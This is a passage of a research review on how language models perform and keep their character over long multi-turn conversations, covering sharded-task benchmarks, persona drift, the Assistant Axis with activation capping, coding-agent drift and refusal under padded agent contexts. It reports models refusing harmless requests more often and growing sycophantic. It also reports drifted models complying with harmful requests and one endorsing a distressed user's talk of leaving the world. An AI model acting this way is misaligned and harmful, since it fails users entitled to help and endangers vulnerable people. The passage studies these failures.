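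The method also depends on knowing beforehand what failure will look like, which is easier with nuts than with an assistant that slowly becomes too agreeable. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on whether models gave in to users. GPT-4o and the people agreed on 98% of debates, where both sides' positions were explicit, but on only 86% of ethical cases and 81% of cases built on a false assumption, where positions were often implied. Long conversations may make judging harder still. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) cites work in which a judge's reliability drifted over successive rounds of adversarial conversation.

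AI judges remove most of the work of reading, but developers check them against human labels, and people sometimes disagree. OpenAI's clinicians, for example, disagreed on about a quarter of cases. In such cases, even if a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, the right answer can still be in doubt.

### Simulated users

Someone also has to hold a long conversation before it can be judged. Testers can avoid this by replaying a recorded history and testing only the model's final reply. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, does so because recorded follow-up questions may stop making sense once a model's first answer differs from the recording. But the model didn't give the earlier replies, so the test can't show whether its own small errors would have built up.

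The alternative is a simulated user, usually a language model asked to play the part. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users. They sorted conversations into 500 kinds of user behaviour and measured how differently two groups of users were spread across them, with 0 meaning no difference. Two groups of real users scored 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the most realistic simulators, scored 0.246 and 0.466 against real users. The simulators resembled real users fairly closely in what they asked for and the background they gave, but less closely in how they communicated.

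In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and tended to give all their information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, the simulators tried something else instead of objecting. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. The simulators also gave higher ratings than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale.

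*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable and concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for human evaluation. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, since a simulator might rank two assistants correctly without behaving much like a person. Training on simulated conversations requires more realistic behaviour. A developer could generate hundred-turn dialogues cheaply and still have few in which the user argues, loses patience or becomes distressed.

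People can weed out unrealistic simulated users, but they also disagree about which ones are unrealistic. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), 82% of 421 user messages seemed natural to most of the people who rated them, but agreement between raters was barely above chance (kappa = 0.057), and individual raters accepted anywhere from 12% to 100% of the messages they saw. The simulated user is also a language model, so it too may drift from its role in a long conversation. If a simulated conversation has gone wrong by turn 80, someone still has to read it to find out which model went wrong first.

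## Experiments on task performance over several turns

Experimenters can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing tasks whose answers a program can check. They can then give a model the same task both in one message and over several turns, and compare the scores. This tests whether performance worsens when a conversation gets longer but its content stays the same, at least for conversations of a few turns.

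### One instruction in three forms

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues devised a test called a sharded conversation, which splits a complete instruction into pieces, or shards, and reveals one per turn.

One example from Laban and colleagues is a school arithmetic problem. Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight and can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long does he need to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model receives the problem in one of three forms:

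- **Complete.** One message contains the whole problem in its original wording.
- **Listed.** One message contains the shards as a bulleted list, with a request to take all of them into account.
- **Sharded.** The first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages add that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

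The listed form is a control, because a low score on it might mean that the rewording lost some information. The researchers also dropped any instruction whose listed form scored below 80% of the complete form's score in a trial run, so good scores on the listed form are partly a result of this selection.

In the sharded form, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It receives all the shards and the conversation so far, chooses the shard that fits best, and rephrases it lightly. The model under test isn't told that more information is coming. It can respond with a question, a discussion of the problem or an immediate answer. If it answers after the fourth message, before the one about the melting, its answer will probably be three hours.

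A program scores each answer, and the conversation ends when one is correct or the shards run out. The best answer counts, so a model gets several attempts in the sharded form and only one in the others. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found that in fewer than 2% of them, mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software put the model at a disadvantage.

### How much models lose

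The main experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each form, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Every model did worse on every task in the sharded form. On average, models lost 39% of their score for complete instructions in the sharded form but kept 95.1% of it in the listed form. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 from Laban and colleagues on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the loss from complete to sharded.

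| Task | Complete | Listed | Sharded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
| Solving arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Captioning tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The average gives each task equal weight, so the 24 points GPT-4.1 lost on Python lowered it about twice as much as the 13 points it lost on summaries.

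Stronger models didn't lose noticeably less performance. Average losses ranged from 34% to 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on complete instructions, lost about 36%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%. Reasoning had protected models from errors planted in their history in the tests by Sinha and colleagues, but it didn't protect them here.

Newer models seem to do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some of the models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The overall improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new comparison as one between the sharded and listed forms, and the original loss measured that way would have been about 36%.

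*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported results for five models on the same six tasks. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss.

These losses are in points, so they aren't directly comparable to the 33% or the 39%. They also depend on the details of the test. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, averaged over the six tasks, but 19.3 in the newer study. Within the newer study, where all five models faced the same conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was 29% smaller than GPT-4o's, so the problem has shrunk since the original experiment but still exists.

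### Aptitude and reliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve some problems, or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues took the ten scores $S$ that a model earned on one instruction in one form and calculated

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

They call $A$ the model's aptitude, roughly its score on a good run, and $U$ its unreliability, the gap between a good run and a bad one. They averaged both over all instructions.

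Laban and colleagues give an invented example with ten instructions. In the complete form, a model solves nine of them on every run and never solves the tenth, so its average is 90. In the sharded form, its average is 60. It might solve six instructions on every run and never solve the other four, in which case aptitude has fallen from 90 to 60 and unreliability is still zero. Or it might solve each of nine instructions on six or seven runs out of ten, in which case aptitude is still 90 but unreliability has risen from 0 to 90.

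Aptitude fell by 16% on average, and unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical sharded instruction, a model's scores on good and bad runs differed by about 50 points.

The contrast is partly a product of the two measures. In four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. A model that solves such a task in five runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so its success rate can fall by half without any change in aptitude. The results show that models can still solve most of these problems on a good run, but not that reliability is a separate ability with its own cause.

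Making a model's word choice less random improves its reliability much less in sharded conversations than on complete instructions. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in sharded conversations it stayed at around 30. This is probably because even the lowest setting leaves some variation, and a small difference in the first reply can change the rest of the conversation.

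### Early answers

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models answering before they have enough information. In one conversation, a user wants a calorie count, and Llama 3.1 8B begins by describing four unrelated pastries. It keeps revising its assumptions as the user provides the actual details, and at the end it gives the calories for only one of the items the user asked about.

On the Python and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first gave an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they first gave one in the last fifth. Answering early may not have caused the lower scores, since the problems that lead models to answer early may also be harder. But the length of the programs also suggests that models build on their first attempts. Correct programs written in sharded conversations were 27% longer on average than correct programs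 written from complete instructions.

In a further experiment, the user ended a sharded conversation with one more message that restated everything. On four tasks, GPT-4o had scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 in sharded conversations. With the restatement it scored 76.6, recovering about half of the loss. The model now had every fact in a single message, as in the listed form, but it still did worse than it would have in a new conversation. So scattered facts can't be the whole problem, and something in the earlier conversation was still hurting performance.

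Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that removing a model's earlier replies partly restored its performance on sharded arithmetic problems. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average gain across six tasks was only 2.7 points, and performance on code got worse.

The number of turns seems to matter less than what happens in them. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions across one to eight messages and tested two models. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight, so more than half of the increase came with the second message. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability was 32, 45 and 56 points with the same numbers of messages, but it peaked at 65 with three.

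Laban and colleagues found no loss in a translation task, in which the user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time over five turns. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the complete document and 40.9 in the sharded form, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. The standard score for translations is crude and could miss problems such as inconsistent wording between sentences. Still, these conversations had about as many turns as the others. The difference is that a model can translate each new pair of sentences without changing its earlier translations, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs makes the previous answer wrong.

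### Patients' follow-up questions

The sharded conversations have a simulated user and an artificial structure. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses questions that real patients asked on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals reply. Each conversation has an initial question and at least two follow-ups, all answered by a professional. The test set has 238 conversations and 948 questions.

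Five models answered the questions in order, with their own earlier answers in the history. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the professional's and gave it 100 if it was correct, 50 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was wrong. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. Over the same three questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell from 72.3 to 47.3 and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Scores then levelled off, with GPT-5 averaging 61.4 on the fourth to sixth questions.

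A sharded conversation keeps the content fixed, but in this test the third question differs from the first, so the decline could come from the model's own earlier mistakes or from harder questions. To test whether earlier mistakes were the cause, Munnangi and Savage replaced the model's previous answers with the professionals' answers. Scores should have recovered if the mistakes caused the decline, but GPT-5's score on the third question dropped from 59.0 to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse, Claude Haiku gained 3.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change.

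Munnangi and Savage conclude that the main cause is harder follow-up questions. Their experiment makes it unlikely that earlier mistakes are the main cause for most of the models, but it doesn't separate the effect of harder questions from a weakness in later turns. A model that handled third turns badly, whatever the question, would score poorly even with a professional's answers in its history, because it would still be answering a third turn. A better test would put the follow-up question and the necessary background into a single message, as the complete form does for the sharded tasks.

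The professionals' answers also averaged only 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5's, so the models had much less text to work from after the replacement. That may be why three models did worse with it.

Munnangi and Savage also found that errors cluster. After a wrong answer, GPT-5's next answer was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. One mistake may make the next more likely, but some patients' cases are also harder than others, and a hard case would produce several wrong answers in a row even if none of them affected the next.

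### Do models misunderstand the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that sharded conversations reveal a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. Training rewards models for being helpful, so a model fills the gaps in an incomplete request with what a typical user would probably want. In a sharded conversation, the simulated user never says the guess was wrong and just adds another fact, which the model may take as approval of its work so far.

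They express the idea as a sum over the things a user might mean:

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_{I}P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C).$$

Here $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is a possible intention of the user and $R$ is a reply. The factor $P(R\mid I)$ describes how the model responds given the user's intention, and $P(I\mid C)$ describes how well it infers that intention from the conversation. A model that is excellent at arithmetic could still fail if it misidentifies the problem the user wants solved.

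To test this, Liu and colleagues added a second model, called a mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows guidelines that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the corresponding complete instructions. They tested three models on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. They put the shards in a natural order so that a confusing sequence couldn't explain the result.

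| Model | Complete | Sharded | With mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The table gives the average of the four task scores. For GPT-5.2 on complete instructions, Liu and colleagues report 92.7, but their four task scores average 91.1.

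The mediator recovers about three fifths of the loss, which supports the view that the models could do the tasks. Forgotten facts seem to explain only a small part of the loss. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation, its score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5.

It is less clear that better understanding of the user produced the gain. The mediator also gathers the facts into one message and removes the assistant's earlier replies. One of its guidelines for arithmetic problems is to collect details only from the user and ignore what the AI said. The improvement could therefore come largely from these two changes. Laban and colleagues recovered almost the full score with the listed form, which doesn't require interpreting the user's habits or intentions.

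Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. This may be true of some real conversations, but it doesn't fit the sharded ones, where the user has supplied every necessary fact by the last turn. The mediator does much better with only that conversation and some general guidelines. Training could in principle teach an assistant to do the same rewriting itself, or to ask a question before it answers.

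The objection about the simulated user is harder to dismiss. A real person would often object to an answer based on an invented detail, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers objected less than real ones, so the measured loss could be too large. Laban and colleagues expect the measured loss to be too small, because real users also change their minds, misunderstand the model and give up. The sharded experiments had no human users, so they can't show which effect is larger.

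The mismatch explanation and the short-data account are compatible. A model trained mostly on single, complete requests gets little practice at waiting for more information or abandoning an answer it has already given. Preference training could have the same effect if raters preferred direct answers over clarifying questions. In either case, the training data would need more conversations in which the request becomes clear gradually. Extra turns with unrelated questions might not help, and training experiments such as the one by Graf and colleagues are a better way to test this.

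### From a few turns to hundreds

The sharded results only loosely fit the idea that short training conversations cause the drop in performance. If they did, the drop should begin near the trained length, but it begins at the second turn, which many training conversations reach. Llama 3.1 8B's performance fell 38% in the sharded form, where most instructions have only three to five shards. Meta's preference dialogues for the Llama 3 models averaged 3.8 turns, so the model failed at lengths its training had covered. The training data may have lacked users who reveal a request piece by piece, which would be a gap in the conversations' content rather than their length.

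Long inputs aren't the cause either. All the sharded tasks fit within 20,000 tokens, and all except summarising usually fit within 8,000. The patient conversations are shorter still, with only about 1,500 tokens by a typical third question, even with GPT-5's long answers. Li and colleagues also replaced models' earlier replies with neutral text in a subset of conversations. Scores rose by 6.9 points when the replacement was short and by 6.8 when it was as long as the original replies, so the amount of text made almost no difference.

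These experiments test the step from one turn to several, and they provide little evidence about what happens over hundreds. Extending the early trend would be a mistake because a decline can level off. In ThReadMed-QA, GPT-5's score fell by about eight points per question over the first two follow-ups, a rate that would have taken it to zero by about the eleventh question, but it stopped falling after the third question. It averaged 60.4 from the seventh question on, though that figure rests on only 24 answers.

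Many turns in a real conversation also don't depend on what came before. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify follow-up messages in public chat logs, and it labeled 36.4% as answerable from the message alone. The problem that sharded conversations expose may never arise for someone who asks an assistant a hundred separate questions, but it may arise repeatedly for someone who spends a hundred turns changing the requirements of one program. In that case, the errors might accumulate or the user might correct them along the way. None of these tests ran long enough to measure which happens.

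## Experiments on whether character holds as a conversation grows

Experiments on character have used much longer conversations than the sharded tests, but the results of two of them seem to conflict. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models fictional characters to play and found that the models returned towards the default assistant character over about a hundred turns. Lu and colleagues started with models in the default assistant character and found that they could move away from it within 15 turns.

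### The same questions after longer histories

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families. They used a system message to have each model play one of eight characters, including the vampire Lestat, the sitcom boss Michael Scott and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. They also ran each model through the same conversations with no system message. These baseline runs are the most relevant to the short-data account because they show how the default assistant behaves.

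The researchers used two sets of 102 user messages. One is an interview about the character's childhood, work and hopes. The other is a set of real chatbot queries, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. Each model answered both sets in two orders, which produced 36 long dialogues per model.

Holding a new 102-turn conversation for every test question would have cost far too much, so the researchers used a method they call dialogue conditioning. They cut each finished dialogue of $t$ turns at $n$ evenly spaced points, so that history number $i$ keeps the first

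$$k_i=\left\lfloor\frac{i\,t}{n-1}\right\rfloor,\qquad i=0,1,\dots,n-1$$

turns. With $t=102$ and $n=10$, the histories have 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 turns. The model receives one of these histories followed by a test question, and its answer never becomes part of the history. Lestat at turn 0 and Lestat at turn 102 therefore face exactly the same question.

The test questions include 450 from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python script. Another 294 come from IFBench, where a program checks whether an answer meets a precise constraint, and 310 are general instructions.

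Dialogue conditioning keeps the question fixed, but a longer history also contains more topics and more of the model's own replies. Context overflow can't explain the results, because the longest dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and every context window held at least 131,000.

### How assigned characters faded

An AI judge scored the replies in each dialogue for knowledge, style and staying in character, and all three scores fell as the dialogues went on. In the task dialogues, the scores were significantly lower by turn 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews they were significantly lower only in the final turns. Larger models lost less of their character than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some.

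As their characters faded, the models' answers became more like the baseline's rather than erratic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for groups of words that distinguished a character's answers from the baseline's. For example, Gemini's version of Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, favoured "Magnificent", while the baseline favoured "As an AI". Over the dialogue, the characters' patterns became rarer and the baseline's became more common. By the end of the full dialogue, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%.

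The models also became safer as their characters faded. At turn 0, the characters complied with harmful requests more often than the baseline did. At every later point they refused significantly more often than at turn 0, and they eventually reached or passed the baseline's refusal rate. When Gemma 3 27B played Lestat, it at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but it refused after 102 turns of interview. The judge that scored refusals agreed with a human rater on 98% of a sample.

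In the interviews, the characters also refused more harmless requests as the history grew. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, Gemma 3 27B at first helped to stage a massacre for a television show but refused after 102 turns. In the task dialogues, refusals of harmless requests fell instead.

Attention decay could explain the fading, because the system message makes up a shrinking share of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites work by Kenneth Li and others (2024) in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight turns. A model can also lose its character when the instruction disappears. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents whose character remains in the conversation after the system-level instruction for it is gone.

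The characters could also fade partly because training dialogues are short, averaging only five to ten turns in existing role-playing datasets. But the length of training dialogues can't fully explain how quickly characters fade, because they faded much sooner in the task dialogues than in the interviews. This difference remained when the researchers compared dialogues with equal numbers of tokens.

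### The baseline without a character

The baseline had no system message and no assigned character to lose. Its answers to the fixed questions should therefore show whether the default assistant itself gets worse when a conversation runs far past the trained length.

Late in the task dialogues, the baseline got worse at following instructions, both on general instructions and on IFBench. The characters had started below the baseline on IFBench, and the gap closed because the baseline declined. The IFBench result is more reliable because a program did the scoring. An AI judge scored the general instructions, and it barely agreed with the human rater (kappa = 0.12), often because both answers were acceptable.

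The refusal gap between the characters and the default assistant closed because the characters refused more often. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report no fall in the default assistant's refusals. A small fall is possible, since some characters ended up refusing more often than it did, but nothing in their account suggests that it became willing to help with harmful requests after a hundred turns, about 25 times the average length of Meta's preference dialogues.

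These results only partly support the idea that training on short conversations makes assistants worse in long ones. The late decline in instruction following fits that idea, but the researchers report no similar decline in the interviews, which have just as many turns. They suggest that the task dialogues had a greater effect because they jump between unrelated subjects. In one ordering, a question about the Haitian dictator known as Papa Doc comes between healthy living and easy ways to make money. The decline may therefore reflect the changes of subject as much as the length, and few real users talk like this for a hundred turns.

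The refusal result is reassuring only for blunt requests, because the harmful questions in XSTest are easy to recognise and unrelated to the preceding conversation. The test doesn't cover users who become more distressed over eighty turns or who gradually persuade the assistant to agree with them.

### Measuring how assistant-like a model is

Lu and colleagues measured character from inside the model. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They averaged the activations over the replies in each role that the model had fully adopted, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

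$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar h_k .$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for the default assistant, $\bar h_k$ is the average for role $k$, and $K$ is the number of roles. To place a new reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations into a single list $h$ and calculate the projection $\langle h,v\rangle$, which measures how far $h$ points in the direction of $v$ and ignores anything perpendicular to it. A high value means the model's activity resembles its activity as the default assistant.

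To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues changed the activations directly. They told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Normally, it answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 conversations on each subject. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns as the user, and the model under test had no system message. In the coding and writing conversations, it drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it moved much further away. All three tested models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

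### What moves a model along the axis

Fifteen turns of coding moved the models less than fifteen turns of therapy, so the number of turns alone does not explain the movement. Lu and colleagues therefore examined the user's messages. They converted 15,000 messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and tested how well these predicted the position of the next reply. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position ($R^2$). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular author's voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away.

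The same message explained only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This may look like a contradiction, but a change depends on two positions and the calculation used only the latest message. Suppose that the position of each reply depends on the message before it plus unrelated noise, and that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of $\rho$. If the latest message explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in position, it explains

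$$R^2_{\text{change}}=\frac{(1-\rho)^2R^2}{2(1-\rho R^2)}$$

of the variation in change. With $R^2=0.65$ and $\rho=0.55$, this comes to 0.10. The two findings are therefore what one would expect if the latest message does most of the work and conversations change subject gradually.

Position in the conversation could still account for some of the 23% to 47% of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the user's messages depend on what came before. A person is more likely to reveal something painful at turn 12 than at turn 1, partly because of how the assistant replied in between. So a long conversation can lead to drift by changing what the user writes, even if the number of turns has no direct effect.

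Models also influence each other's style in conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models on controversial subjects. When copies of the same model debated, they settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the subject. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

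Drift along the Assistant Axis matters because it is associated with harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues used 2,750 opening turns to move models to different points on the axis, then asked harmful questions in the second turn. Models further from the assistant end gave more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both lie about equally far from the assistant. These conversations had only two turns, so a change of character can do damage even in a short conversation.

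### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end. At selected layers (successive stages of the model's calculation), a program applies

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0),$$

where $v$ now has length one and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. With a threshold of 10, a position of 7 rises to 10 and a position of 12 stays the same. The researchers set the threshold near the default assistant's average position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

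Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Several longer conversations were also replayed with capping. In one of the originals, a simulated user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, Llama recognised the message as a sign of serious distress.

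With capping, developers can limit drift without retraining the model, but they need access to its activations. Capping works on a harmful first request as well as on a late reply, so its success doesn't explain why the drift began and isn't evidence that conversation length caused it. Lu and colleagues also did not test any reasoning models or leading commercial models.

### Fitting the two studies together

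In one study, a model playing a vampire became more like an assistant, while in the other, an assistant became more like a mystic. Both moved away from their starting character, so neither result requires a general tendency to move towards or away from the default assistant character.

The subject of the conversations explains part of the difference between the two studies. Many of Luz de Araujo and colleagues' task messages are practical questions, the kind that kept models near the assistant end in Lu and colleagues' study. In one conversation from the latter study, Qwen began as a broker of illegal stock tips and consistently answered unethical questions. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range. It then refused a question about fake passports in half of the runs.

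The interviews fit this explanation less well. Questions about feelings and childhood memories should keep a model away from the assistant end, and models did stay in character longer in the interviews. But they still refused more harmful requests as the interviews went on, and late in the interviews they refused more often than in the task dialogues. This may be because a blunt final question about killing someone triggers the assistant's usual refusal, even after a hundred turns of playing a vampire. The studies also measured different things, one outward behaviour and the other internal activity.

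The conversation lengths in the two studies barely overlap. The shortest history that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, apart from the empty one, has 11 turns, and Lu and colleagues stopped at 15. In the longer study, the answers changed as the history grew even though the test question stayed the same, so something about a growing history matters. In the shorter study, 15 turns about coding caused little drift. Neither study varied the subject and the length independently over a hundred turns.

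### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, came closer to separating length from content. They collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, of 28 to 2,484 user turns each. At various points they copied the session, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language the assistant liked best, and discarded the copy.

An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 3 if it denied having preferences, as a cautious assistant might, and 0 if it simply chose Python. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

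Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns, interrupting the coding with a personal question, and 17 models had an average gap of at least 0.30. This qualifies Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character but doesn't contradict it, because Lu and colleagues measured replies about code.

The gap usually appeared early. The table shows its size for four Claude models after increasing numbers of agent steps, which are single actions such as running a command.

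| Model | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

The session averages nearly eight steps per user turn, so 25 steps are about three turns. Most of the change had happened by then, and more than a thousand further steps added little. In the full set of sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap shrank slightly between the early and late parts of a session. In most of these measurements the model received a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, which could have hidden an effect of length. But when the researchers supplied the complete history, the gap still didn't grow over the session.

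Ding and colleagues also replaced the real session history with a shuffled session or one from an unrelated project, and the effect was almost the same. They conclude that real agent work in general causes the shift, rather than the length or details of a particular session.

Their comparison with a fresh chat complicates this conclusion. For Sonnet 5, the gap was 0.20 between real sessions and filler, but 0.68 between real sessions and a chat with no history, so the meaningless filler alone lowered the score by about 0.48. Some of the shift may therefore come from the length of the text before the question, whatever its content, although the oddness of the filler could also have had an effect.

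Imitation is another possible cause. All 23 models continued a session that came from Claude, so most of them were reading another model's replies and may have copied its confident, personal tone. Ding and colleagues didn't test all of the models after long sessions of their own.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so the model may not have drifted at all. Larger gaps are more reliable. Haiku 4.5's gap was 0.90 with one judge and 0.82 with another when the researchers repeated the test with more answers. Response length is a check that doesn't need a judge. When asked for a single command with no introduction, three of the four Claude models typically wrote about seven times as much after the main session as after filler.

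Choosing a favourite language is not a safety failure, and this kind of drift may be mostly unrelated to harmful drift. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis, its activations moved as intended, but its answers to the personal questions did not become more assistant-like. A developer who monitored only the axis could miss this change in behaviour.

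Inserting a short reminder of two messages worked better. One told the model that it was an AI without preferences, and the other demonstrated a brief answer. In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Similar messages about unrelated matters, such as converting units, raised it to about 2, so part of the gain came from any orderly interruption. The reminder also describes almost exactly what the judge rewards. Even so, the model could give the cautious answer late in a long session, which suggests that it had not lost the ability.

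The gap varies widely among newer models. In a September 2026 extension, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 (the largest in the study), 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Differences in training could explain this, but so could how each company wants its assistant to talk about itself. For example, a model that readily names a favourite language may be behaving as its developer intended.

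## Experiments on refusal of harmful requests in long contexts

In the role-play dialogues, refusals became more common as the history grew. This counts against the idea that safety training stops working beyond some length, so that a model complies in a long context with a harmful request it would refuse in a short one. Experiments with agents and long documents test this idea at greater lengths and with more varied material.

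### Padding an agent's context

*When Refusals Fail* uses AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests for agents to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, with simulated tools. It also includes harmless tasks, which show whether a model can still do the work. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding. They used a language model to judge whether the agent refused and a rubric to score how much of the task it completed.

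The table shows what happened when random tokens followed the task description.

| Model | Stated context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | fell by about 10 points |
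| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

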